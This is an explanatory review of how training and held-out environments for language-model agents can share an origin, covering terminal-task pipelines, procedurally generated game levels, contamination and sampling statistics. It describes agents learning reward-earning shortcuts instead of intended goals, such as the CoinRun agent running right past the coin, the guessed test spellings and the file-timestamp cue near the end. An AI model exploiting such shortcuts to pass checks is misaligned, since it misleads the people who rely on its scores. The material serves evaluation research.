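# Shared Generators and Authors Between Training and Held-Out Agent Environments

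## What does it mean for training and held-out environments to share an origin?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs commands, calls tools or clicks buttons, reads the results, and continues until it finishes the task or runs out of turns. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. The tasks take place in small artificial worlds called environments. To find out whether an agent has learned something general, developers test it in environments they kept out of training, called the held-out set.

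Training and held-out environments often come from the same source, which may be a program, a chain of language-model prompts, a family of templates or a group of people. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* that most evaluations go further and train and test agents within a single environment. When the source is shared, a high held-out score doesn't show whether the agent has become good at the skill being tested or only at the kind of task that source produces.

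### How an agent learns from an environment

Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, used a very simple set-up to train three small models to work at a Linux command line. On each turn, the model writes some reasoning and one shell command, and the shell's output is added to the conversation. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, with at most 16 turns per attempt. After each attempt, a set of tests checks the machine, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not.

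The training algorithm turns these rewards into changes in the model's weights. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), one of the common algorithms that Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, set out in their survey, the push that an attempt receives depends on how it compares with the other attempts at the same task:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

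Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a push of about +1.73 and each failure one of about −0.58. If all succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the task. The formula doesn't account for why an attempt succeeded, so a success that comes from skill at Linux gets the same push as one that comes from a lucky guess about how the task's writer usually names files.

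### One terminal task in parts

People use the word "environment" in different ways. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for the rules of interaction, and calls the goal, the starting conditions and the success check a "task" within those rules. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, found that the boundary between the two words is fuzzy in practice. The broad sense, in which an environment includes its task, is more useful for questions of origin because the same person or program usually writes all the parts together.

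*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 4,567 terminal environments and includes the main files of one small example. In this example, a Java program is supposed to read a log of dated events and write a report with the number of events per month, but it has two bugs. The program crashes because it expects dates like 03/14/2011, while the log uses "Mon Mar 14 2011" with a time and time zone. After the agent fixes this, the report is still wrong because Java's calendar numbers months from zero, so January appears as month 00.

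| Part | In the Java task |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Repair the program so that it compiles, runs and writes correct monthly totals |
| Starting state | A Linux container with Java 17, a log of ten events and the faulty program |
| Tools | A shell, through which the agent reads and edits files and runs programs |
| State changes | Whatever Linux and Java do with a command: an edit to the source code, for instance, leaves the report as it was until the agent compiles and runs the program again |
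| Verifier | Tests on the report, which pass if it has five lines, no month 00, three events for April 2011 and ten events in all |

### Four kinds of origin

A *procedural generator* is a program that uses fixed rules to turn random numbers into instances. Zhang and colleagues write it as a function $E = g(z)$, where the random draw $z$ determines features such as the layout, the objects and the goal. BabyAI, one of the five environments that Xi and colleagues used, is a grid world generated this way. A program places rooms, doors and objects and composes an instruction, such as fetching a ball of a certain colour. A new random seed produces a new level from the same rules.

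*Templates* are fixed patterns with slots. The text-based household game ALFWorld has six, which *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) lists as pick and place, examine in light, clean and place, heat and place, cool and place, and pick two and place. Filling the slots of "heat and place" with an egg and a table gives one instance, and using a potato and a shelf instead gives another.

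A *synthesis pipeline* is a chain of language-model calls and checks that writes whole environments. In the pipeline of Gandhi and colleagues, a model first writes a task description for a randomly chosen category, complexity level and scenario, along with hidden notes on the correct end state. It then writes the container, with up to three rounds of correction, and then the tests. Finally, OpenAI's o3 attempts each task 16 times, and the pipeline discards the roughly half that o3 never solves. The remaining 3,255 tasks therefore depend on both the prompts used to write them and the abilities of o3.

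*Human authors* are the fourth kind of origin. Barber and Denain describe a market of start-ups, data vendors with large pools of contractors, and teams inside the AI companies, where a task typically costs $200 to $2,000. Some of the firms that build training environments also take orders for benchmarks, although an employee of one start-up said there were 10 to 20 times as many orders for training environments.

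A task can have several layers of origin. The Java task began with a beginner's question on the programming forum Stack Overflow about converting text into a date. A model in the pipeline of Shen and colleagues read it with three linked questions, one of which had an answer about months numbered from zero, and drafted a task around both problems. Another model call turned the draft into files and tests. The task therefore comes indirectly from the forum users, directly from the pipeline, and also from the people who wrote the pipeline's prompts.

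### Five levels of holding out

How much a test can reveal depends on how far back along this chain the developers made a change. The shallowest change is a *new seed*. Suppose a small program filled the Java task's log with random events and recomputed the totals in the tests. With a new seed, the dates and counts would differ but everything else would stay the same, including both bugs, so an agent that had only memorised the two edits would pass.

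With a *new template*, the skeleton changes too. The log program might now count duplicate events twice, or split lines at commas inside quotation marks. The memorised edits are useless, but the agent still works on a small Java project in the same folder, with the same log format, a report with one line per month, and tests that read the report. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* uses this kind of hold-out. Its agents trained on four of the ALFWorld task types and saw "cool and place" and "pick two and place" only at test time, in the same household world.

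A *new environment from the same suite* takes the agent out of the Java project. In another of the environments by Shen and colleagues, the agent must write a shell script that archives a set of project folders and reports on the result. This environment shares no files with the Java project, but Claude Opus 4.6 produced the entire suite, in one file layout and under one set of checks. Some of what the environments share is visible only in the prompts used to generate them. For tasks from Stack Overflow, the prompt tells the model to use a linked question for a second fault, which appears only after the agent has partly repaired the first. The Java task follows that recipe exactly. An agent trained on many such tasks could learn to look for another bug after fixing one, which is good practice anywhere and especially useful in this suite.

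Environments by the same writer can also share that writer's unstated conventions. The tests for the archiving script required four exact spellings in the report that the instruction did not give, including "ok" for a successful archive. All five attempts by GPT-5.4 failed on them, while the reference solution passed because the same model had written both the solution and the tests. Shen and colleagues caught this flaw by auditing tasks that no attempt solved. Such an audit would presumably miss a convention that agents sometimes guess, and training would reward the guess.

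Even a random split at this level needs care, because 1,312 of the 4,567 environments are rewrites of others in the suite. A careless split would put some tasks in training and their rewrites in the test set. This problem does not affect Shen and colleagues' headline results, which come from outside benchmarks.

A *new generator or pipeline* replaces the writer and the prompts. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write 13,565 terminal tasks, each from a random combination of nine attributes, such as the subject area, the programming language, the kind of verifier and a persona like an on-call engineer investigating a night-time alarm. Java is not on their list of languages, so a log-repair task from this pipeline would more likely involve Python or Go. But a language model still writes the instruction, the container and the tests, and pipelines borrow from one another,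 so two with different names may share a good part of their material. Ivison and colleagues took three of their nine attributes from another team's list of skills, and they note that the Terminal-Lego pipeline draws on Stack Overflow, as SETA does.

The largest change is to use *new authors*. Whoever designs a pipeline chooses its categories and decides what a finished task looks like, and can carry the same ideas into the next pipeline. People who did not work on the training set would write the log-repair task from their own experience. They might use a vague user complaint as the instruction, or write tests that run the repaired program on a second log. Linux, Java and the ordinary habits of programmers would stay the same, because they are part of the subject itself. The three terminal studies above use Terminal-Bench 2.0, a human-curated benchmark of command-line tasks, as the held-out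 set with new authors.

Held-out sets at the first three levels share an origin with the training set, and only a new pipeline or new authors can produce one that doesn't. The interaction format (the form of the commands, the turn limit and how output is returned) also often stays the same at every level. However, Ivison and colleagues found that their trained 9-billion-parameter model kept a gain of at least 8 points in three formats it wasn't trained in.

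### Unseen, out-of-distribution, contaminated

A test item is unseen if it was not among the training items, but it is out-of-distribution only if it comes from a different probability distribution than they do. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 grid-world levels and training uses a random 900 of them. The other 100 are unseen, but they come from the same distribution as the training levels.

In papers on agents, "out-of-distribution" refers to very different things. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), the out-of-distribution games have seven or eight objects, while the training games have four to six. In *From Word to World* (2025), the term covers ALFWorld scenes with new layouts or new types of room, under the somewhat confusing labels "OOD-Seen" and "OOD-Unseen". These tests differ from training in size and scenery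 respectively, but neither involves a new origin.

A model's result on a test can depend on what is new about the test, so the label "out-of-distribution" alone tells a reader very little. *Divergent Paths* (2026) studies a model that predicts whether an agent's attempt will succeed from the record of its work, and uses the label for both agents and benchmarks that are absent from training. The predictor did well on unfamiliar agents. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, its score rose from 0.795 to 0.835 as the training data covered more agents, compared with about 0.86 for familiar agents. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it did no better than a model without the training.

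Contamination is a separate problem, in which test items leak into the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, distinguish exact duplicates, which repeat a test item word for word, from semantic duplicates, which have the same logical core in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. By that definition the new-seed version of the Java task is a semantic duplicate of the original, so training on one and testing on the other involves both contamination and shared origin. Environments can also share an origin without contamination. The archiving script has the same writer as the Java task, but it teaches nothing about Java dates, and a search for duplicates should not flag it.

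An experiment in the same paper shows both effects. Spiesberger and colleagues split 250 problems from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form, into halves and trained the open model Olmo 3 on worked solutions to one half. Accuracy on that deliberately contaminated half rose from 66.0% to 87.9%. On the unseen half, it rose to 87.3%. On TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles from elsewhere, it stayed near 28%. Leaked items cannot explain the gain on the unseen half, so it must come from something the two halves share. The flat TrueDetective score is weak evidence, since Olmo 3 was close to guessing there from the start. The pattern also does not always appear. On short Python exercises from the benchmark MBPP, the same procedure added 16.6 points on the training half and only 2.4 on the other.

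Checks for contamination don't show whether training and held-out tasks share an origin. Ivison and colleagues found no run of 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) shared between their task descriptions and those in Terminal-Bench. Gandhi and colleagues point out that they generated their tasks before Terminal-Bench 2.0 was released. Both are sound arguments against verbatim leaks, but a new batch of held-out tasks from the training pipeline could pass either check.

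Gains on held-out tasks may depend heavily on whether those tasks share an origin with the training tasks. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, and its score rose from 10.7% to 53.3% on held-out tasks from their own pipeline but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This contrast does not isolate the effect of origin, because Terminal-Bench is also far harder, and a small model has little room to show progress on tasks that are mostly too hard for it. A fair comparison would match the difficulty and separate the loss on new instances from the loss on a new origin. Researchers who trained agents on procedurally generated games faced the problem of loss on new instances years earlier. For language-model agents, the question is how much of a good held-out score would remain if the tasks came from a different origin.

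## What did procedurally generated game levels show?

Game developers used procedural generators decades before machine-learning researchers did. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (Risi and Togelius, 2019) describes *Rogue* (1980), a dungeon game whose creators wrote a level generator so that the game could surprise them when they played it. *Elite* (1984) fitted thousands of planets into 64 kilobytes of memory by rebuilding each star system from its random seed whenever a player arrived.

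Reinforcement learning researchers adopted level generators to stop agents from memorising. A classic benchmark was a set of old Atari games with fixed levels and very little randomness, and researchers commonly tested agents on the same levels they had trained them on, so a high score could come from a memorised sequence of moves. A generator could supply as many new levels as researchers wanted, and agents trained on enough of them did equally well on levels they had never played. But an agent could still learn habits that worked on every level from one generator and failed elsewhere, and testing it on more levels from that generator would never reveal the problem.

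### CoinRun and Procgen

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) built a simple platform game called CoinRun to measure how much agents memorise. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and touching an obstacle ends the level. A seed determines the whole level, and there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) seeds.

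The researchers chose a number of seeds, trained an agent on those levels alone for 256 million steps, and then measured how often it reached the coin on levels from other seeds. They did this for training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and for an agent that got a new level in every episode. The difference between success on training levels and success on new ones is the instance gap. With the better of the two neural networks they compared across all these training sets, it shrank as follows:

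| Levels in training | Success on training levels (%) | Success on new levels (%) | Instance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The number of levels needed depends on the game. In RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the cells around it and must reach a goal, the gap was still 11.7 points with 16,000 training mazes. It fell to 0.9 points at 64,000 and was gone at 128,000. The number of levels needed also depends on the agent. The smaller of the two networks, trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels, still did 1.7 points worse on new levels than on the ones it trained on.

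*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. In its standard test of generalisation, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game (200 in an easier version) and is tested on the full range of levels from the same generator. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The paper also showed that the older way of testing, in which agents play levels in a fixed order as in an Atari game, could be misleading. Agents trained this way became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but when the order was random at test time, they performed as if they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

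So the protocol detects memorised levels very well, but it can't detect a habit that works on every level, because the test levels come from the same program as the training levels. In CoinRun, the coin is at the far right for all 4.3 billion seeds, so an agent that understands coins and an agent that just runs to the right past the obstacles would both have an instance gap near zero. Telling them apart requires levels that the CoinRun generator doesn't make.

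### Generated levels against human-designed ones

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) had already run a test of this kind in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, using four arcade games that came with five human-designed levels each. In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers. In Zelda, the player finds a key and a door in a maze with enemies. In Solarfox, the player collects gems while dodging bullets, and in Boulderdash, the player collects them under falling boulders. For each game, the researchers studied the human levels and wrote a generator that imitated their main components, with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Each generator could produce around 10⁸ different levels at low difficulty and around 10²⁴ at high difficulty.

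Some agents trained on generated levels of constant difficulty. Others trained with progressive difficulty, which started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The agents were then tested on two sets of 30 generated levels, one of medium and one of maximum difficulty, and on the five human-designed levels.

The raw scores are hard to compare because the levels offer different numbers of points. In Boulderdash, the agent trained at constant maximum difficulty scored 8.32 on hard generated levels and between 5.08 and 10.28 on the human ones, which looks like almost no loss. But the most it could have scored was 29.8 on the generated levels and 44 to 58 on the human ones. (The paper's text says 20 for the human levels, which doesn't fit its own table of results.) Dividing each score by the maximum for its level, and taking the agent that did best on hard generated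 levels in each game, gives a fairer comparison:

| Game | Difficulty in training | Share of maximum score, hard generated levels | Share of maximum score, average of five human levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | Progressive | 57% | 0% |
| Zelda | Progressive | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | Constant, maximum | 28% | 14% |
| Solarfox | Constant, maximum | 63% | 64% |

The most striking case is Frogs, where a win is worth one point. The agent's score on the hard generated levels therefore means it won 57% of them, but it won no games on any of the five human levels. Justesen and colleagues describe the two sets of levels as comparable in difficulty. If they are right, nearly all of the 57-point difference is an origin gap. However, the comparison depends on their judgement, and five levels is a very small sample.

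In Boulderdash, the agent's share of the points was about half as large on human levels as on generated ones. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since an agent that pressed random buttons also got a larger share on generated levels (12%, against about 4% on human ones). In Solarfox, the agent's share did not drop on average, although one of the five human levels was clearly harder for it than the rest. The Solarfox figures come from a single training run, so they are the least certain in the table.

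The researchers call this problem "overfitting on a higher level". The agent copes with endless new levels, but it has fitted its behaviour to the kind of level the generator makes, rather than to particular levels as in ordinary overfitting. Adding more seeds doesn't fix this, because each one produces another level of the same kind.

To find out why the games differed so much, they generated 1,000 hard levels per game and plotted them with the human levels on a two-dimensional map that placed similar levels close together. In Solarfox, the human levels fell inside the groups of generated ones. In Boulderdash, all five lay far outside, probably because the people who drew them left a fixed amount of open space while the generator made irregular caves. One human Frogs level has a river in the row where the player starts, which the Frogs generator never produces. The other four lay near one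 small group of generated levels, and the researchers don't know exactly why the agents failed on those. Distance on the map doesn't explain the Zelda result well either, because the human levels lay among the generated ones and the agent still lost more than half its share of the points. A map like this can show that two sets of levels look different, but levels that look alike on it may still differ in ways that affect the agent's performance.

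### "Get the coin" or "go right"?

In Justesen and colleagues' experiment, the human-designed levels differed from the generated ones in many ways at once. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed only one rule. They trained an agent on the Procgen version of CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end next to a wall. Then they tested it on levels generated the same way, except that the coin was at a random place the agent could reach.

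The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

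*CoinRun* (2023), a replication, trained an agent on 100,000 levels, more than six times the number at which the instance gap had practically closed in the original CoinRun experiments. With the coin moved, the agent picked it up in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to judge how often an agent gets the coin just in passing, picked it up in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

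The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The part of the system that estimates future reward had instead learned to give the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Fresh levels from the original generator would not have revealed any of this.

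When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even a limited range can be enough, since an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level at test time. But it's hard to predict how much variation a given task needs. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When they let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

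The regularity an agent learns from can also be a ratio in the generator's settings, which is much easier to overlook than a coin that never moves. In another maze game, the agent collected keys and was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting every one was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

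To run these tests, researchers had to suspect that a particular feature mattered and have access to the code that controlled it, but they didn't need new authors or even a new generator.

### The case against relying on seeds

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general argument about benchmarks. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training on the test levels. If researchers can control a generator only through its seed, their only real choice in designing a test is how many levels to train on, which can be one, a small set (as in Procgen), or all but a few held-out levels. They write that the last option "does not test for zero-shot generalisation beyond avoiding memorising", but they think it should be the minimum standard in the field, since the usual alternative was to test agents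 on their own training levels.

Kirk and colleagues' main complaint is that choosing levels by seed doesn't allow precise tests. A researcher may want to know whether an agent can handle more enemies than it has ever met, or a familiar enemy in an unfamiliar kind of room. But the researcher can't tell from a seed how many enemies a level has, and would have to label the levels one by one or work out how the generator builds them. They therefore recommend environments in which the researcher sets the important factors directly and a generator fills in the details.

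They illustrate this with friction and gravity in a simulated world. In training, either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 stays inside the training range. With both at 0.5, each value is within its training range, but the combination is new. With friction at 0.2, the value itself is outside the range. All three tests use unseen conditions, but an agent could easily pass the first and fail the third.

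Kirk and colleagues don't oppose generators, which are often the only practical way to get enough variety. Some recent studies use them in the way the survey describes, with good reason. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) draws separate pools of levels from one generator of physics puzzles, because the size of a pool gives exact control over the diversity of training. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compares ways of training simulated four-legged robots, and one of its test sets is a second random draw of 2,048 levels from the distribution on which its simplest method trains. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but good results on that test set would be weak evidence that the robots can cope with terrain from anywhere else.

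However, researchers can vary only the factors that designers thought to make adjustable, such as friction and gravity. Anything the designers took for granted stays the same in every test, and finding it requires levels from a different source.

### Hand-made test levels

Several groups used a generator only for training and designed the test levels by hand. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents to reach a goal in a grid world with obstacles. The simplest generator placed blocks at random, which rarely produced anything like a wall, and agents trained on these levels failed in mazes designed by people.

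Their alternative, PAIRED, trains a second program to place the blocks. Two agents attempt each layout, and the program's reward is the difference between their scores. An impossible maze gives no reward because both agents fail, so the program learns to make layouts that one agent can solve and the other can't yet. Agents trained against it did better in the human-designed mazes, which shows that the choice of generator matters for success on levels that people design. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later found that PAIRED agents solved a hand-made maze called Labyrinth 46% of the time, while agents trained with ACCEL, a method that repeatedly edits existing levels, solved it 73% of the time. Each method had five training runs, and the standard errors were around 20 points, so it is uncertain which method does better on this maze.

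A much larger experiment used XLand, a 3D world of ramps, floors and movable objects in which up to three players pursue goals such as putting a cube on a certain floor. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) generated both the training tasks and a main test set, and kept the test tasks a minimum distance from the training tasks. They also wrote 42 test tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The training generator would produce many of these extremely rarely or never.

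In the generated test set, the final agent earned some reward in every task that a human could solve. On the hand-written tasks, it reached at least 65% of the best possible score on average. We can't subtract one result from the other to get an origin gap, because the researchers scored the generated tasks relative to their best agents and the hand-written ones against a theoretical ceiling. The individual hand-written tasks are more informative. In one, the agent had to reach an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that never occurred in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up. The researchers leave open whether the agent was looking for a hidden ramp or just moves objects around when it is stuck.

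The agent failed some tasks in which a chasm separated it from its target. It could have built a bridge, but it fell in and was trapped. The generator for the training worlds never made a place the agent couldn't get out of, so the agent had never had a reason to be careful near an edge. This is the same problem as the coin, but in a far richer world and with an agent that had played 700,000 different games. Stooke and colleagues could find it because they had written tasks that broke the generator's rules.

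In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) did something similar with two-dimensional physics puzzles. In every level, the agent must use motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. They trained the agent on random levels and tested it on 74 hand-made ones in three sizes. It solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones, and made slow, uneven progress on the large ones.

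The generator could in principle have produced all 74 levels. But levels that a person draws, such as a car or a pinball table, belong to a tiny, orderly subset that random sampling would almost never reach. The results therefore show that training on disorderly levels can prepare an agent for orderly ones, at least when they are small. They can't show how much of the agent's difficulty with large levels arises because a person designed them, since large levels are harder anyway and, as Matthews and colleagues note, large random levels are more often unsolvable and so less useful for training.

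A hand-made test set can still closely resemble the training set. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) tests agents on 150 hand-designed grid problems, and all but six are divided into equal rooms like the training levels. The designers focused on awkward placements of objects and doors, so the set tests planning much more than how agents handle unfamiliar surroundings. In XLand and Kinetix, too, the team that built the training world wrote the test tasks and kept the same controls and physics.

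### From game agents to language-model agents

The logic of the coin experiment applies directly to language-model agents. If two strategies succeed equally often on everything a pipeline produces, the reward does not favor the right one. More tasks from the same pipeline can close the instance gap without changing the origin gap. Held-out sets drawn at random from a pipeline's output are also the kind of test that Kirk and colleagues considered weak.

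These numbers don't carry over to language models. The terminal-task collections described earlier contain between about 3,000 and 14,000 tasks. That many levels would nearly close the instance gap in CoinRun but leave more than ten points in RandomMazes. The game agents, however, started from random weights and learned about coins and walls only from the generator. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about Linux before its first terminal task, so it may need far fewer tasks to stop depending on the details of particular ones.

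Pretraining should also make some wrong strategies less likely. The CoinRun agent received only the screen image, with no instruction about the coin. A language model can be given the instruction "collect the coin" and has learned from pretraining what a coin is. Kirk and colleagues expected agents trained from scratch to fail on values not seen in training, and thought progress would require some kind of prior knowledge. They cite two systems in which pretrained language models helped agents follow new instructions.

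The XLand results agree with this. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the agent scored 39% of the upper limit with no extra training and 77% after about 30 minutes of practice on each task, while a new agent with the same amount of practice scored 9%. Broad earlier experience can make later training on a narrow set of tasks much more effective. But that experience doesn't determine what the agent will learn about details that the instruction omits, such as the exact spellings that the tests for the archiving script required.

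Language-model environments are also much richer than platform games. An agent that repairs a program in a real Linux container uses the same tools it would use at work, so more of what it learns is likely to be useful elsewhere. But the richness also makes the remaining regularities harder to find. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin was always on the right, and could move it by changing the generator's code. In a pipeline of language-model calls, the equivalent regularity might be output files named in a certain way or a second bug hidden behind the first. Some of these regularities come from the prompts, which a researcher can read and change. Others come from the model that writes the tasks, so a researcher can't remove them by editing a line of code.

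## Why can a shared origin raise the held-out score?

A simple model of how environments are made explains why more levels from the training generator could not have revealed the origin gap in games.

### Sampling in two stages

Suppose that chance first picks an origin $g$ from a population of origins $G$, which might include every pipeline, template family and group of authors that could write terminal tasks. That origin then produces environments according to its own probability distribution, $P_g$. A developer takes one origin, $g_0$, and trains an agent on $n$ of its environments, $e_1, \dots, e_n$. If $s(e)$ is the probability that the trained agent succeeds in environment $e$, the agent has three different average scores:

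$$S_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e_i)$$

$$S_{\text{same}} = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P_{g_0}}[s(e)]$$

$$S_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G}\,\mathbb{E}_{e \sim P_g}[s(e)]$$

$S_{\text{train}}$ is the average on the training environments, $S_{\text{same}}$ the average on fresh environments from the same origin, and $S_{\text{new}}$ the average on environments from new origins. The total drop from training to new origins then splits into two parts:

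$$S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{new}} = (S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{same}}) + (S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{new}})$$

The left bracket is the instance gap and the right bracket is the origin gap. Because the origin gap compares sets of matched difficulty, $G$ should contain only origins whose tasks are about as hard as those of $g_0$. Otherwise the right bracket also includes a difference in difficulty, as when comparing the *Endless Terminals* tasks with Terminal-Bench.

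A same-origin held-out set is a sample from $P_{g_0}$. As the set grows, its average score gets closer to $S_{\text{same}}$, and it measures the instance gap more accurately. It can't measure the origin gap at any size, because all its environments share the training environments' origin.

Language-processing research relied on this kind of test for decades. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) recounts that researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test parts, and that by 2019 models had reached human-level scores on many such tests. Other studies then found that some high-scoring models depended on simple heuristics that failed on data sampled differently.

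### How much information do 1,000 environments carry?

To estimate $S_{\text{new}}$, a developer needs test environments from several origins. Suppose there are five new generators with 200 environments each. An agent's results within one generator tend to be alike, because a feature that makes one of its environments easy probably makes others easy too. Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between generators. The *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to Kish's work on survey sampling, is the factor by which this grouping raises the variance of the average score. With $m$ environments per generator and $\rho = 0.2$, it is:

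$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 199 \times 0.2 = 40.8$$

Since 1,000 divided by 40.8 is 24.5, the 1,000 environments provide about as much information about $S_{\text{new}}$ as 25 environments, each from a different generator. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, the standard error of the average is about 10 points, whereas a calculation that ignored the grouping would give 1.6 points.

More environments from the same five generators would hardly help. With 400 each, the effective number rises from 24.5 to 24.8, and it cannot exceed 25 (five divided by 0.2). Fifty generators with 20 environments each would also produce 1,000 environments, but these would be equivalent to about 208 independent ones.

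The value of 0.2 is only an assumption. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, so 0.2 would be high for a group of students. The correlation can be higher in language-model benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. That implies a design effect of about 9 and a $\rho$ of roughly 0.5. The value also depends on the agent, since it would be near zero for an agent that does equally well everywhere.

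With only a few generators, the usual corrections for grouping also tend to produce standard errors that are too small. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a common minimum. With one generator, no correction is possible, because nobody can use a single origin to estimate how much scores vary between origins. Keller, Deemer and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in their commentary *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*. An exercise trial tested three training loads and a control condition, each on its own campus. The women who lifted the heaviest loads lost the most body fat, but the reason could have been the load or something about their campus. Recruiting more women on the same four campuses would not have shown which it was, just as ten thousand more tasks from one pipeline would not show how an agent does on tasks from another.

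The design effect accounts only for precision. It assumes that the five generators were chosen at random, independently of the agent. If the agent trained on those generators, the average is also too high by the origin gap, and adjusting the standard error can't correct that.

### What learning theory adds

The two-stage model comes from research on "learning to learn". In Baxter's (2011) *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a learner receives tasks drawn from a distribution, then examples of each task. Here, the tasks correspond to origins and the examples to environments. Baxter proves that good results on the training tasks carry over to new tasks from the same distribution if there are enough tasks and enough examples of each.

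The two requirements are separate, so the proof doesn't show that more examples can make up for too few tasks. For an error tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires more than 50,000 tasks. That number comes from a worst-case guarantee and is a poor guide to how many origins an agent needs in practice. Baxter also warns that what a learner learns from a single task is likely to be specific to that task.

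Baxter's learner can still train on examples of each new task before it has to perform. In domain generalization, a later field, the learner cannot do this. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, give the example of sorting blood cells by type. The distribution of cells differs from patient to patient, and a program trained on past patients must sort a new patient's cells without any labels from that patient.

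Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, work out how many such sources a learner needs to learn laws that hold everywhere and ignore patterns peculiar to one source. They also point out that an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of the sources and only errors in the rest. Similarly, a respectable $S_{\text{new}}$ could hide several origins in which the agent fails completely.

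Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives an upper limit on the error in new domains. Some of its terms shrink as the training data grows. Another depends on how far the new domains' distributions are from the training ones, and more samples from the training domains don't reduce it. The theorems are about classifiers, while an agent acts over many steps and gathers its own data, so their numbers don't apply directly to agents.

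### A cue that works throughout the origin

A pipeline might write a correct ten-file program, check that it runs, and then put a bug into one file. That file will usually have the latest modification time. An agent asked to repair the program can find the bug by reading the code, or it can use the timestamp as a shortcut and open the newest file. The position of the coin in CoinRun is the same kind of shortcut.

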